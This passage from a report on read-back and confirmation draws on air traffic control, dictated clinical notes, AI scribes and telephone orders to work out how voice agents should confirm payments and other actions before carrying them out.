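Few uncorrected read-back errors cause harm. Chen and colleagues estimate that US airports have one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without authorisation) for every 163,000 errors that tower controllers fail to correct. They assume one read-back error per hour on each frequency, day and night. Cardosi's tower tapes, which left out the quietest hours, contained only 0.4 per hour. Even at that rate, the estimate is only one incursion per 65,000 uncorrected errors.

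The figure is so low partly because other checks follow hear-back. Controllers watch where aircraft go, and airliners have a second pilot. One pilot read back a heading of 060 instead of 080, then called again to check the number, probably because someone else in the cockpit had heard it correctly.

#### Which errors get through

Near airports, controllers corrected 79% of the wrong altitudes and 76% of the wrong frequencies that pilots read back, but only 50% of the wrong speeds and 45% of the wrong headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that wrong altitudes and frequencies stand out because controllers assign the same ones repeatedly, while a heading can be almost any number.

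Longer messages lead to more read-back errors. In the 1993 study, clearances with at least five pieces of information made up about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. In the 2006 study, Prinzo and colleagues found strict errors in 3.8% of read-backs when the controller covered one topic, such as altitude or speed, and in 25.7% when the controller covered four.

### Why controllers miss a wrong read-back

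Controllers miss read-back errors in large part because they expect to hear what they just said. A controller who has said "two hundred knots" may hear it again even when the pilot says something else. In one exchange that Cardosi transcribed, a pilot read back a 200-knot speed limit as 300 and also got the altimeter setting wrong. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed the speed.

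A busy controller may also miss a read-back error because he is already thinking about the next instruction. In August 2009, a small plane and a helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes US accident investigators, who listed a controller's personal phone call among the probable causes. The call distracted him from his duties, which included correcting the pilot's read-back of a radio frequency.

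Pilots and controllers can also rely too much on each other. Cardosi notes that some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back their best guess and hope the controller will correct it. If the controller isn't listening closely, neither of them has really checked the instruction.

Similar call signs cause a different kind of mistake, in which the wrong pilot takes the instruction. In one case near an airport, a controller told flight 203 to turn left and descend, and flight 785 from the same airline read the instruction back. The instruction was repeated correctly, so a controller who didn't check the call sign would have missed the mistake. Controllers caught all seven cases of this kind on the 1996 tapes. In 79 other exchanges, the pilot and controller used different call signs for the same aircraft. Controllers left about half of these mismatches uncorrected, though none caused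 a problem.

*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) examined 386 incident reports and found that similar call signs, pilots' expectations and controllers' workload were among the main causes of these errors.

When a pilot replies only "roger", the controller can't do a hear-back, because the reply shows that the pilot heard a message but not which one. Near airports, pilots answered 5% of instructions with only an acknowledgement, and some just clicked the microphone.

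### Flying Tiger 66

On 19 February 1989, Flying Tiger Line flight 66, a Boeing 747 cargo flight from Singapore, was approaching Kuala Lumpur when the controller told the crew to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Boeing 747-249F N807FT, Sunday 19 February 1989*). The crew understood this as "to 400" and descended below the minimum altitude (Flight Safety Australia, *Fatal misunderstanding brought down Flying Tiger*, 2017). The aircraft hit a hillside, killing all four people on board.

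In *Flying Tiger Line 66*, Albright gives the pilot's read-back as "Okay, four zero zero." The read-back revealed the mistake, but the controller didn't act on it. The controller may have taken it for a shortened version of the correct altitude, "two four zero zero," because pilots often drop digits.

Albright traces the accident first to the controller's wording. The correct instruction was "descend and maintain two thousand four hundred feet", which leaves no room to mistake "two" for "to". But the crew should also have known that 400 feet was far too low, because no part of the approach went that low until just before landing. The aircraft hit the ground 6.5 nautical miles from the runway. The first officer, who was flying, had complained earlier about not having a chart for the approach. A chart would have let the crew check the altitude without relying on what they had heard.

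### Preventing errors before the read-back

Controllers and pilots use fixed phrases so that fewer misunderstandings arise. Prinzo and colleagues point out that "three five zero" alone could be a heading, an altitude or a speed, and that words such as "heading" and "knots" make clear which is meant. These words don't always prevent mistakes. One pilot, told to fly heading 310 at 210 knots, read back "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller missed the error.

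Controllers say most numbers one digit at a time, though altitudes such as "two thousand four hundred" are an exception. "One five" and "five zero" are much harder to confuse than "fifteen" and "fifty", the pair confused in the parcel example. In 1992 the FAA also allowed controllers to repeat an altitude in grouped form for emphasis, such as "one seven" and then "seventeen". The Volpe Center warns that this may confuse pilots whose own languages group numbers differently. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) describes an experiment in which both the form of the numbers and the amount of information affected how well pilots remembered a clearance.

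Some words have only one permitted use. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife when one began an unauthorised take-off while the other was still on the runway. Controllers now use "take-off" only to give or cancel permission to take off, and say "departure" at other times. Similarly, "roger" means only that the pilot received the message, while "wilco" means the pilot will comply.

A text data link avoids many of these problems because the controller sends an instruction to one aircraft's screen, where the crew can reread it. Lennertz and colleagues studied the Kansas City tapes to estimate what such a link could achieve. Eight of the nine read-back errors involved radio frequencies, which controllers could send as text. A controller can still choose the wrong aircraft or type the wrong value, though, and a pilot can still misread the message.

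### Software that checks read-backs

Researchers have built software that compares the controller's instruction with the pilot's reply and warns the controller if the two don't match. Exact matching would produce far too many warnings, because pilots shorten and reorder what they repeat. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* gives a language model worked examples, including one in which it should ignore "ehm" and another in which "two-fifty" is a colloquial form of 250 knots.

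Chen and colleagues used an early speech recogniser to check hold-short read-backs at Kennedy. The software would have given false warnings for 18 of 199 correct read-backs (9%). If only 0.6% of read-backs are wrong, as on the tapes, 1,000 read-backs would contain about six errors but produce about 90 false warnings, and controllers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If the software waited to see whether the controller corrected the error, it would avoid some unnecessary warnings, but not the false ones.

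Later systems detect more errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) reports that a combination of methods found 81% of read-back errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a language model with a small classifier to sort pairs of messages into correct read-backs, known types of error and messages that fit neither. Their system was right 91% of the time and supplied a suitable correction for 97% of faulty read-backs. But it worked from text in a partly synthetic dataset, so it didn't have to cope with misheard speech. The 91% figure also doesn't separate missed errors from false warnings. If the remaining 9% were spread evenly across correct and faulty read-backs, false warnings would again greatly outnumber real ones in ordinary traffic.

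The most direct way to check read-backs automatically is with a single model that processes speech from both the controller and the pilot. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes one that picks out the call sign, command and value from each message and compares them. The model correctly accepted a read-back in which the pilot left out the airline's name and detected an error in another. These are only two case studies, so they don't give an error rate.

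A developer could use the same idea by having a second model compare a recording of the user's request with the agent's tool call. The second model would need to make different mistakes from the first, because if both wrongly transcribe a number in an address as "fifty", the comparison won't catch the error.

### What carries over to a voice agent

With a voice agent, the user is in the controller's position and the agent is in the pilot's. The agent reads the command back, and the user has to notice any error.

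An agent has some advantages over a pilot. A developer can make it read back every important value every time, instead of answering with the equivalent of "roger". If it reads back the values from its tool call, it also avoids the mistake of the pilot who repeated the right frequency but dialled the wrong one. The user has only one conversation to follow, while a controller may be handling many aircraft.

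Unlike controllers, users aren't trained to listen for errors. They also don't know a set of standard phrases, so they may correct the agent in ways it doesn't expect. Even so, when RoomLine asked callers a question and waited, they objected to errors more often than the controllers did. When it carried on without waiting, they objected less often. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but asking one short question and waiting may make up for users' lack of training. A developer who copies the aviation habit of reading back and carrying on would lose that benefit.

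The bigger difference is how often the first hearing is wrong. Pilots read back about 0.6% of instructions incorrectly, and catching 68% of those errors leaves errors in about 0.2% of instructions. If an agent gets 10% of its commands wrong, the same catch rate leaves errors in 3.2%, or 16 times as many. Current agents get email addresses and unfamiliar names wrong far more often than that, so a single read-back can't make them as reliable as a pilot. The agent should ask about doubtful words before it reads anything back, as pilots do when they say "say again" instead of guessing.

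Aviation also has checks after the read-back. A controller who misses a wrong heading in the read-back can still see on radar that the aircraft is turning the wrong way and give a new instruction. If a user misses a wrong amount when confirming a bank transfer, there may be no warning until the money has gone. For such actions, developers should add a later check where possible, like a short delay before the transfer and a written notice with a button to cancel it.

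## What do dictation and telephone orders in medicine show about checking?

Hospitals have two ways to check what doctors say when other people will act on it. When a doctor dictates a note, software or a typist turns it into text, and the doctor reads and signs it. When a doctor phones in an order, a nurse writes it down and reads it back while the doctor listens for mistakes. A voice agent can use either method to check a transfer, by showing it to the user on a screen or reading it aloud.

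The evidence on dictation is better, because researchers can go back to the recording and count the errors that everyone missed.

### Dictated notes, before and after checking

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated at two US health systems in 2016. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited the draft, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared all three versions with their own transcript of the recording.

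An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care. Indirect effects, such as a billing error, also counted.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 15% |
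| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 21 | 8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. Comparing these rates is unfair to the doctors, because they saw only errors that a professional had already missed. The transcriptionists also had the recording, while the doctors relied mostly on memory, often long after dictating. The median time between getting the text back and signing it was more than 23 hours, and one note went unsigned for 146 days. A user who hears an immediate read-back at least remembers what they said.

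The signed notes had fairly few errors, slightly fewer than the 0.45 per 100 words that an earlier study by some of the same researchers found in typed notes. But people had checked the dictated notes twice, while a voice agent usually has only the user to check its work. Zhou and colleagues were already worried about hospitals that drop the transcriptionist and leave all the editing to the doctor.

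#### Which errors the doctors corrected

The most useful numbers for a designer are the counts of each type of error before and after the doctor's review, shown in the table. Some rows overlap because the researchers classified each error by both its form and its subject.

| Type of error | Left by the transcriptionist | Left after signing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 31 | 12 | 61% |
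| Medication | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Unclear pronunciation | 99 | 58 | 41% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Number | 12 | 10 | 17% |
| Diagnosis | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| Physical examination | 15 | 15 | 0% |

Some of these counts are small, but the pattern is plausible. Doctors often fixed text that was obviously wrong, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the doctor had said "follow up in 3 to 5 days". They rarely fixed a wrong number or a missing word, because the sentence still read well. The relatively good result for medication is encouraging because it suggests that doctors may look harder at the parts of a note where an error can hurt someone.

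In one case, a doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The speech recogniser dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored the words. The signed note therefore called for the drug every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

Some doctors may have signed their notes without reading them at all. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A wrong digit in a payment is harder to notice than a blank, so a user could also tap "confirm" without catching it.

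### Using a record system by voice

Dictating a note only produces text. In *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) tested something closer to a voice agent by having doctors use speech to operate an electronic health record as well as to fill it in. Thirty-five emergency doctors in Sydney each did a simple task and a complex task, both with speech and with keyboard and mouse. For the simple task, they assigned themselves to a patient and recorded an assessment. For the complex task, they looked up vital signs, added a diagnosis, placed an order and wrote a discharge note.

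The researchers counted 137 errors with speech and 26 with the keyboard, leaving out typing slips such as missing full stops. They judged that 43 of the speech errors and 9 of the keyboard errors could cause major harm. The complex task also took 17% longer with speech.

This trial repeated an earlier one, which had found 138 errors with speech and 32 with the keyboard. Before repeating it, Hodgson and colleagues listed 33 problems with the first set-up, made the voice commands more reliable and installed newer software. Typing slips fell sharply, but the more serious errors did not.

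The result is weaker evidence against spoken orders than it seems. In the repeat trial, speech produced 35 potentially major errors on the simple task and the keyboard produced 1, but on the complex task, which included the order, each method produced 8. The trial was also small, and the software is now about ten years old.

For a voice agent, the kinds of error matter more than the totals. Hodgson and colleagues attributed 98 of the 137 speech errors to the technology, including the way the programs worked together. In the first trial, problems included selecting the wrong patient, entering data in the wrong field and opening the wrong part of the record by voice command. A doctor can proofread "blood glucose 7.2", find every character correct and still miss that it is in another patient's record. A voice agent therefore has to confirm where a value is going as well as what it is. For a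 bank transfer, that means naming both the sending and receiving accounts.

Hodgson and colleagues excluded doctors with a pronounced speech impediment, so their trial doesn't help with the shortage of evidence on impaired speech.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a whole consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor then edits and signs. The draft is harder to check than dictation because the doctor never spoke its sentences and has to compare them with a memory of the conversation.

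#### How often the drafts are wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted, and got 565 notes. They found 13,678 possible errors, and 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived, slightly more than one per note on average.

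With a filter that strict, the total depends heavily on the method. Omissions made up 23% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, but between 54% and 86% in other published audits. The share of notes with an omission varied much less between studies. It was 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% in the only other study that counted this way. Fox and colleagues advise hospitals buying a scribe to ask the maker how it measured any error rate it quotes.

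Their most interesting finding for voice agents comes from a single consultation, in which the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back. Two of the three products recorded it as care the patient had received. One consultation can't show how common this error is, but it resembles the trouble that language models had with self-corrected commands in the tests by Pahwa and colleagues.

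In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated AI-generated notes from their own patients' visits. More than 80% of the notes were free of significant errors, but a few contained errors that could have caused serious harm. According to *Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post by Praxis EMR, which sells medical record software, 18% of the rated notes had omissions, 11.5% had invented content and 9.3% had material that didn't belong.

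Bala (2026), in a commentary on the same pilot, describes a note that wrongly recorded diabetes for a woman, another that included an instruction to start aspirin nobody had prescribed, and a third with the wrong dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Bala reports that 94.7% of notes had no serious errors. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft with a serious error every day.

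Even these rates could be too low. The 31 doctors in the pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes and, according to Taylor and colleagues, rated 356 of them. The ratings came from the same doctors whose checking is in question, so the results would not include any errors they overlooked.

#### Errors that read well

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that a Dutch-language scribe used in a cardiology clinic made some obvious errors. It turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". After a patient talked about past cancer treatment, it once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which is much more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor would write.

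A scribe can also transcribe every word correctly but attribute a statement to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of the technology, explains that a scribe can record a doctor's question as a fact the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. It warns that fluent text may discourage the scrutiny needed to find such errors. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2026 survey of British GPs, 38% of the 141 current users said that having several patients or carers in the room led to more errors. This is consistent with the trouble that voice agents have with bystanders.

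AI scribes make mistakes with exact values too. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested one that could see as well as hear, using simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or 2%. Nine of the errors were dates of birth, and another recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Most of the errors were wrong entries and only ten were omissions, so a careful reader would usually have had a wrong entry to spot.

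#### Whether clinicians catch the errors before signing

Nobody seems to know how many of these errors clinicians catch. *From authoring to editing* (2026) points out that the safeguard assumes clinicians actually review the draft and are good at finding errors in it. The published evidence doesn't test either assumption. Studies of scribes in use have mostly measured the time scribes save and the burden on doctors.

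In the GP survey, 44% of respondents said they found errors in between 10% and 30% of the documentation. Forty-one percent said they corrected nearly all of it, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. A GP who corrects very little may have a good scribe or may be reading carelessly, and we can't tell which from a survey.

In a US Veterans Health Administration comparison, researchers gave recordings of standardised visits to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians, according to RT Magazine. Thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in every case, UW Medicine reports. This is a good reason to treat AI notes as drafts, as the researchers recommend, but it doesn't show what happens to a draft once a busy clinician has edited it.

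A voice agent that turns a long conversation into an action has the same problem. If a user spends ten minutes discussing flights and then says "book that one", the agent's summary may be fluent but give the wrong date. To catch the error, the user has to check the summary against ten minutes of talk instead of one remembered sentence. It would be safer for the agent to confirm each detail as it comes up, then read back the important ones just before booking.

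### Write it down, read it back, get confirmation

A nurse who takes an order by telephone follows three steps. Suppose a doctor orders fifteen milligrams of a drug.

1. The nurse writes the order down.
2. The nurse reads the written order aloud.
3. The doctor confirms it or corrects it.

Writing the order down before reading it back helps catch errors. If the doctor says "fifteen" but the nurse hears "fifty" and writes 50, reading from the paper exposes the mistake. If the nurse instead repeats "fifteen" from memory and then writes 50, the doctor has confirmed a different order from the one on the chart.

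Hospital inspectors take the sequence of steps seriously. According to Relias Media's *Signing, dating, and timing your verbal orders*, they ask staff how they take a telephone order and want everyone to give the same answer. A nurse who can't reach the chart should write the order on scratch paper and read it back from that.

#### The US rule and its change in 2026

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, included reading back critical test results in its 2004 safety goals. A critical result is one that may need urgent action, such as a dangerously high potassium level. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* explains that the aim was to prevent errors in spoken drug orders and make sure somebody acted on critical results.

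The rule later required staff to write down and read back any verbal order or critical result before acting on it. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) shows it deleted as a separate requirement from 1 January 2026. The accompanying note covers rules that were replaced by more direct ones as well as rules that were moved into the guide for inspectors.

Three requirements on verbal orders remain in the hospital manual, according to the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025):

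- The hospital keeps verbal orders for medication to a minimum.
- Only staff whom the hospital has authorised may accept and record verbal orders.
- The practitioner responsible for the patient dates, times and authenticates every order.

The Joint Commission says it still expects American hospitals to read orders back. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also expects hospitals to include read-back in their policies on verbal orders, and it instructs inspectors to check for a "read back and verify" process.

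The first of the three requirements is the most interesting for voice agents, because the best way to keep an order from being misheard is to avoid speaking it. If the user is holding a phone, the agent can show the payee and amount on the screen and let the user type a correction.

### Safeguards for names and numbers

Zhou and colleagues give two examples of the errors that clinicians worry about most on the telephone. The recogniser recorded a 17-year-old patient as a 70-year-old, the same confusion as between fifteen and fifty. It also recorded "Rapamune 4 mg" as "Verapamil 4 mg". Rapamune helps prevent rejection of a transplanted kidney, and verapamil treats high blood pressure and heart conditions.

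Clinicians can prevent such mix-ups by spelling the drug's name. For numbers, they can say "one five" instead of "fifteen", much as air traffic controllers do. They can also say what the drug is for. A nurse who hears "verapamil, to protect the new kidney" has a reason to stop and ask, even though the name was clear.

Giving the reason works because it doesn't depend on the sound of the drug's name. A voice agent could use a payment reference in the same way. If the user says "send Ann fifteen dollars for the bus" and the agent hears fifty, the mismatch between that amount and a bus fare might be large enough to justify a question.

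But the reason for a prescription won't distinguish between two drugs for the same complaint. The vision-enabled scribe recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. Doctors prescribe both combinations to men with urinary symptoms, so the reason would probably have fitted either, and only spelling out the names or looking at the packet would have helped.

AAPC's *Training Tool*, a set of tips for nursing homes, tells staff to write down the order, read it back, and spell back any name that sounds like another. For unusual or complex orders, it suggests having a second person listen. A second listener protects against one nurse mishearing the order, but two people on a bad line can easily make the same mistake.

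Voice agents can get a name wrong even after the caller spells it, so an agent should also check the name against a source other than the audio. When Zhou and colleagues couldn't make out a drug order on a recording, they looked at the patient's medication list. An agent that refills prescriptions can do the same. If the drug it heard isn't on the list, it should ask before refilling. This check won't help with new prescriptions, because the doctor may well be ordering a drug the patient has never taken.

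### What a count of caught errors leaves out

*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) applied read-back, a practice from aviation, to the critical results that laboratories often phone to wards. Misunderstood calls were a known source of avoidable error, and asking the person on the ward to repeat the result lets the laboratory correct anything misheard.

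Every correction in such a call is good evidence that read-back catches some errors. The number of corrections equals the number of errors only if the caller noticed them all.

Suppose laboratory staff make 1,000 calls and correct 30 wrong read-backs. If they caught every error, there were only 30. If they caught 68%, as the air traffic controllers on Cardosi's tapes did, there were about 44 and they missed 14. If they caught 50%, there were 60 and they missed 30. The laboratory's log would show 30 corrections in all three cases. A drop in corrections is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that ward staff are mishearing less or that laboratory staff have stopped listening to the read-backs.

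To find the missed errors, somebody has to compare what the caller said with what the listener wrote. Zhou and colleagues could do this for dictation because they had the recordings. A voice-agent developer can compare tool calls with recordings that users have agreed to share. A more direct test is to have the agent deliberately read back some wrong amounts to volunteers in a trial with no real money, and count how many object.

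Read-back also can't correct an error that the speaker believes. If a doctor has the wrong patient in mind and orders a drug for Mr Jones instead of Mr James, the nurse can write down and repeat the order perfectly. The doctor may notice the mistake on hearing the name again, but the read-back matches the order. An agent has the same problem when a user misremembers an account number.

#### Calls that never happen

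Read-back only helps when someone makes the call and the right person answers. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory examined hospital reports of cases in which a clinician was not told of a critical result. In most of them, the laboratory never reported the result. In others, it called the wrong doctor or the wrong number, or the doctor was slow to respond. Only some reports mentioned a failure to read the result back.

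Staff chose to file these reports, so they can't give a rate. A missing result is also easier to notice than a misheard one, because somebody eventually asks for it. But the reports help explain the Joint Commission's current priorities. The goal for critical results in its *National Performance Goals* (2025) requires hospitals to specify who reports a result, to whom and how quickly, but doesn't mention read-back.

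One hospital study, *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, tried to reduce failed read-backs by changing which doctor was called first. The first call usually went to the doctor who had admitted the patient. The researchers instead tried calling the doctor who had most recently written in the patient's record, which seems sensible because that doctor is more likely to be looking after the patient now.

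A hospital in Padua, Italy, replaced phone calls to doctors with computer messages. The trade magazine MLO reports that this notified doctors faster and eliminated telephoning errors. The second result was inevitable once the calls stopped, and a message can still go to the wrong doctor or sit unread.

#### From errors to harm

The studies of written notes don't show how many patients the remaining errors hurt. Zhou and colleagues, Hodgson and colleagues, and Taylor and colleagues all graded errors by the harm they could cause. Zhou and colleagues also checked later records for the three important words that doctors had left blank and found no sign that the gaps had carried over.

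Read-back is worth doing for a drug order because it sometimes corrects a wrong dose and takes only a few seconds, though neither read-back nor proofreading has been shown to save lives.

### Placing orders by voice in 2026

Doctors have been able to enter orders by voice for at least a decade. In Hodgson's trials, the doctors who spoke the orders were entitled to place them, and the software only carried them out. An AI assistant that picks an order out of a consultation also has to decide that "let's get a potassium level" was an instruction and "we could check your potassium" was not.

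Under the Joint Commission's requirements for US hospitals, an AI assistant can prepare an order, but the responsible practitioner still has to authenticate it. The requirements also allow only authorised staff to accept verbal orders, which seems to prevent software from taking one as a nurse would.

However, the authentication rule doesn't require the doctor to sign before anyone acts on the order. A prior signature isn't necessary when a nurse takes the order, because the nurse has read it back and can question a strange dose. If a voice assistant sent an order straight to the pharmacy and collected the doctor's signature that evening, the hospital might satisfy the rule even if the patient had already taken the wrong drug.

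A better model is the guidance for human assistants who type notes and orders for doctors. The American Medical Association says that an assistant without authority to submit orders should leave them pending until a licensed or certified person has verified and activated them. It also encourages assistants to repeat orders back, especially for new medication. An AI assistant can easily do both, and these checks are more important for an AI than for a human typist because it may invent an order that nobody gave.

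The person who activates a pending order still needs to check it properly. The doctors in Zhou's study signed notes that contained blanks, and they may have less patience with a queue of twenty orders at the end of a clinic. Clinicians also already override computer alerts. The assistant could make the check easier by showing the patient, drug, dose and frequency together, and by offering to play the few seconds of speech behind each order. The doctor could then compare the text with a recording, as the transcriptionists could. The assistant should not draft an order if it has no such speech to play.

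## How should a confirmation be worded and timed?

Suppose a user says "Send Ann fifteen dollars from checking on Friday", and the agent hears "fifty". It prepares a transfer of $50 to Ann Reed, one of two people called Ann in the user's contacts. Before sending the money, it could ask for confirmation in either of these ways:

- Poor: "Okay, I've got your transfer to Ann. Is that right?"
- Better: "Fifty dollars, five zero, from checking to Ann Reed, this Friday. Should I send it?"

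Even a careful listener would say yes to the poor version, because it would sound the same for $15 and $50. It also doesn't make clear which Ann will get the money, and "I've got your transfer" could mean the agent has already sent the money. "Is that right?" invites the answer "right", a word people use constantly and one that Alexa picked out of background talk in Portland.

The better version states every value that affects the payment. Adding "five zero" gives the user a second chance to notice the number, much as air traffic controllers may say an altitude in two forms. The surname rules out the other Ann. "Should I send it?" makes clear that the money hasn't been sent yet and that saying yes will send it.

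The agent leaves out the bank's reference and Ann's account number, which the user probably doesn't know by heart. Every extra item makes the important ones easier to miss, and a caller can't skim or reread a long reply, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out. But the agent should mention any fee the bank charges.

### Speaking the right values

An application can build a payment confirmation by filling a template with the amount, accounts, payee and date from the tool call. But the voice model may not speak the template as written. OpenAI says that GPT-Live paraphrases text an application gives it to say aloud, and suggests that the application control the audio itself when it needs exact wording. Payment confirmations need exact wording because a paraphrase like "fifty to Ann, coming up" would drop the surname and the date.

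Some values, such as email addresses, need to be spelled out. OpenAI recommends that the agent ask for an email address character by character and then read back the exact result. Amazon gives similar sample instructions for Nova Sonic, its speech-to-speech model, in which the agent asks for and confirms a name, then an email address, and finally reads a booking code back character by character. Confirming one value at a time also makes it clear which value a "no" refers to.

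If the user corrects one digit, OpenAI wants the agent to repeat the whole corrected number before using it. Repeating every detail of a transfer would be safer, because the language model writes a new tool call after a correction like "no, fifteen" and could change the payee or the date while fixing the amount.

Careful wording can't make up for poor speech recognition. The agents that Ray and Barres tested often stored a wrong value even when instructed to ask for a spelling and read it back, so the user should type a new payee's details if possible.

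### Asking about the doubtful part

If the agent is unsure only about the amount, it should confirm it before reading back the whole transfer. Google Cloud advises designers to repeat only the information that needs confirming, so it prefers "You mean $80?" to "Do you want to pay $80?" This works well for checking a number mid-conversation but poorly as the last question before a payment, because a user who says yes hasn't agreed to a payee.

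"Fifteen or fifty?" is better still, because the user has to name the amount instead of agreeing to the agent's guess. Its flaw is that the answer will be one of the two words the agent has just confused. Latif and colleagues, who use this question as their main example, leave open how to phrase such questions and how often the answers resolve the ambiguity.

Gulati, a developer, describes a similar problem in live calls in *STT Disambiguation in Voice Agents*. After resetting a caller's password, the agent asked whether the caller wanted to try it now or later. Many callers said "now", but the recogniser transcribed it as "no", and the agent ended the call instead of staying while they logged in. Setting the recogniser to favour "now" was unlikely to help, because that technique works best for uncommon words.

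Gulati changed the agent to ask whether the caller wants to log in "right away" or later, since people tend to answer with the words they have just heard. The agent also now treats a bare "no" as a probable mishearing and asks again, which adds about three seconds. Gulati calls this a work in progress and gives no failure rates from before and after the changes, but the reasoning is sound. For the transfer, the agent could ask "One five, or five zero?" because the answer would be much harder to mishear.

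The user must still be able to give an answer the agent didn't offer. If the user meant sixteen dollars, neither option is right, and an agent that accepts only those two will force a wrong answer.

### Explicit or implicit?

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) studied how 20 people responded to confirmations in 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. One system used mostly implicit confirmations, and the other used only explicit ones.

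In one call, a traveller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The traveller had to reject the wrong destination and answer the question. Over the next few turns, the system replaced Winsum with Utrecht and then Zutphen.

| Type of confirmation | What the system had understood | Number | Average reply (words) | Callers who said nothing |
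|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Correct | 211 | 1.7 | 0% |
| Explicit | Wrong | 116 | 3.4 | 2.6% |
| Implicit | Correct | 87 | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| Implicit | Wrong | 29 | 7.1 | 10.3% |

Callers used about twice as many words to respond to a wrong implicit confirmation as to a wrong explicit one, which gives a speech recogniser more chances to make errors. They were also more likely to say nothing after a wrong implicit confirmation, although that happened only three times (10.3%). The two systems had different voices and spoke at different lengths, so the type of confirmation may not explain all of the difference.

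These figures don't show how many errors callers caught, because Krahmer and colleagues left out cases where a caller accepted a wrong value. RoomLine's calls are better evidence, and its callers objected to wrong values far more often when the confirmation was explicit.

Even an explicit question doesn't guarantee a clear answer. When the system in Krahmer's study asked callers to confirm something wrong, they used a word like "no" only 56.6% of the time. Some just gave the right value, as RoomLine's callers did.

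Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmations and switching to explicit ones when problems arise. This makes sense for timetable queries, where an early mistake means the caller needs another turn to correct it, but is riskier for bank transfers, where the money may already have gone by the time a problem is noticed.

Their mostly implicit system gathered all the details and asked one explicit question about the whole journey just before it looked up a train, which is a better model for payments. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, found that people preferred a final confirmation, with fewer confirmation turns, when the system made no errors, and explicit confirmations when it did make an error. The agent can therefore mention values in passing as it collects them, check the doubtful ones, and always ask one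 explicit question before it acts.

### What should count as a yes?

A user may say "yes" without agreeing to a payment. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* warns that the word can confirm an appointment slot, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. It recommends having a language model interpret the answer in context, because lists of keywords and exact phrases miss meaning that depends on what was said before.

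For payments, the agent should interpret corrections and objections generously but require a clear yes before it sends anything. If it misses a genuine yes, the user loses a few seconds while it asks again, but if it acts on a yes the user never gave, the user may lose the money.

Murmurs are a particular danger because an agent that responds to every sound could take an "mm-hmm" as permission. On the realistic calls in τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues measured how often agents correctly ignored sounds that needed no response (an "mm-hmm", a cough, or a remark to somebody else). OpenAI's model ignored 6% of them on average, Google's 54% and xAI's 57%. In one call, an agent was saying "To confirm, you want to exchange the puzzle" when the customer told someone else, "Give me a moment." The agent stopped and replied, "Sure, take your time," which did no harm in that case.

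The application should also ignore any "yes" that arrives before the user has heard the amount. A server can finish generating speech while the user's device still has a second of it left to play, so the application has to track what the device has played.

Nobody seems to have compared different forms of answer on a current voice agent, but each has fairly predictable weaknesses:

| Answer | Could overheard talk supply it? | Main weakness |
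|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Easily | It doesn't show which amount the user heard |
| "Send fifty dollars" | Rarely | The agent may mishear the amount again |
| A key press during a phone call | No | The caller may have to take the phone away from their ear |
| A tap on a button that shows the payee and amount | No | The user needs a screen, and may tap without reading it |

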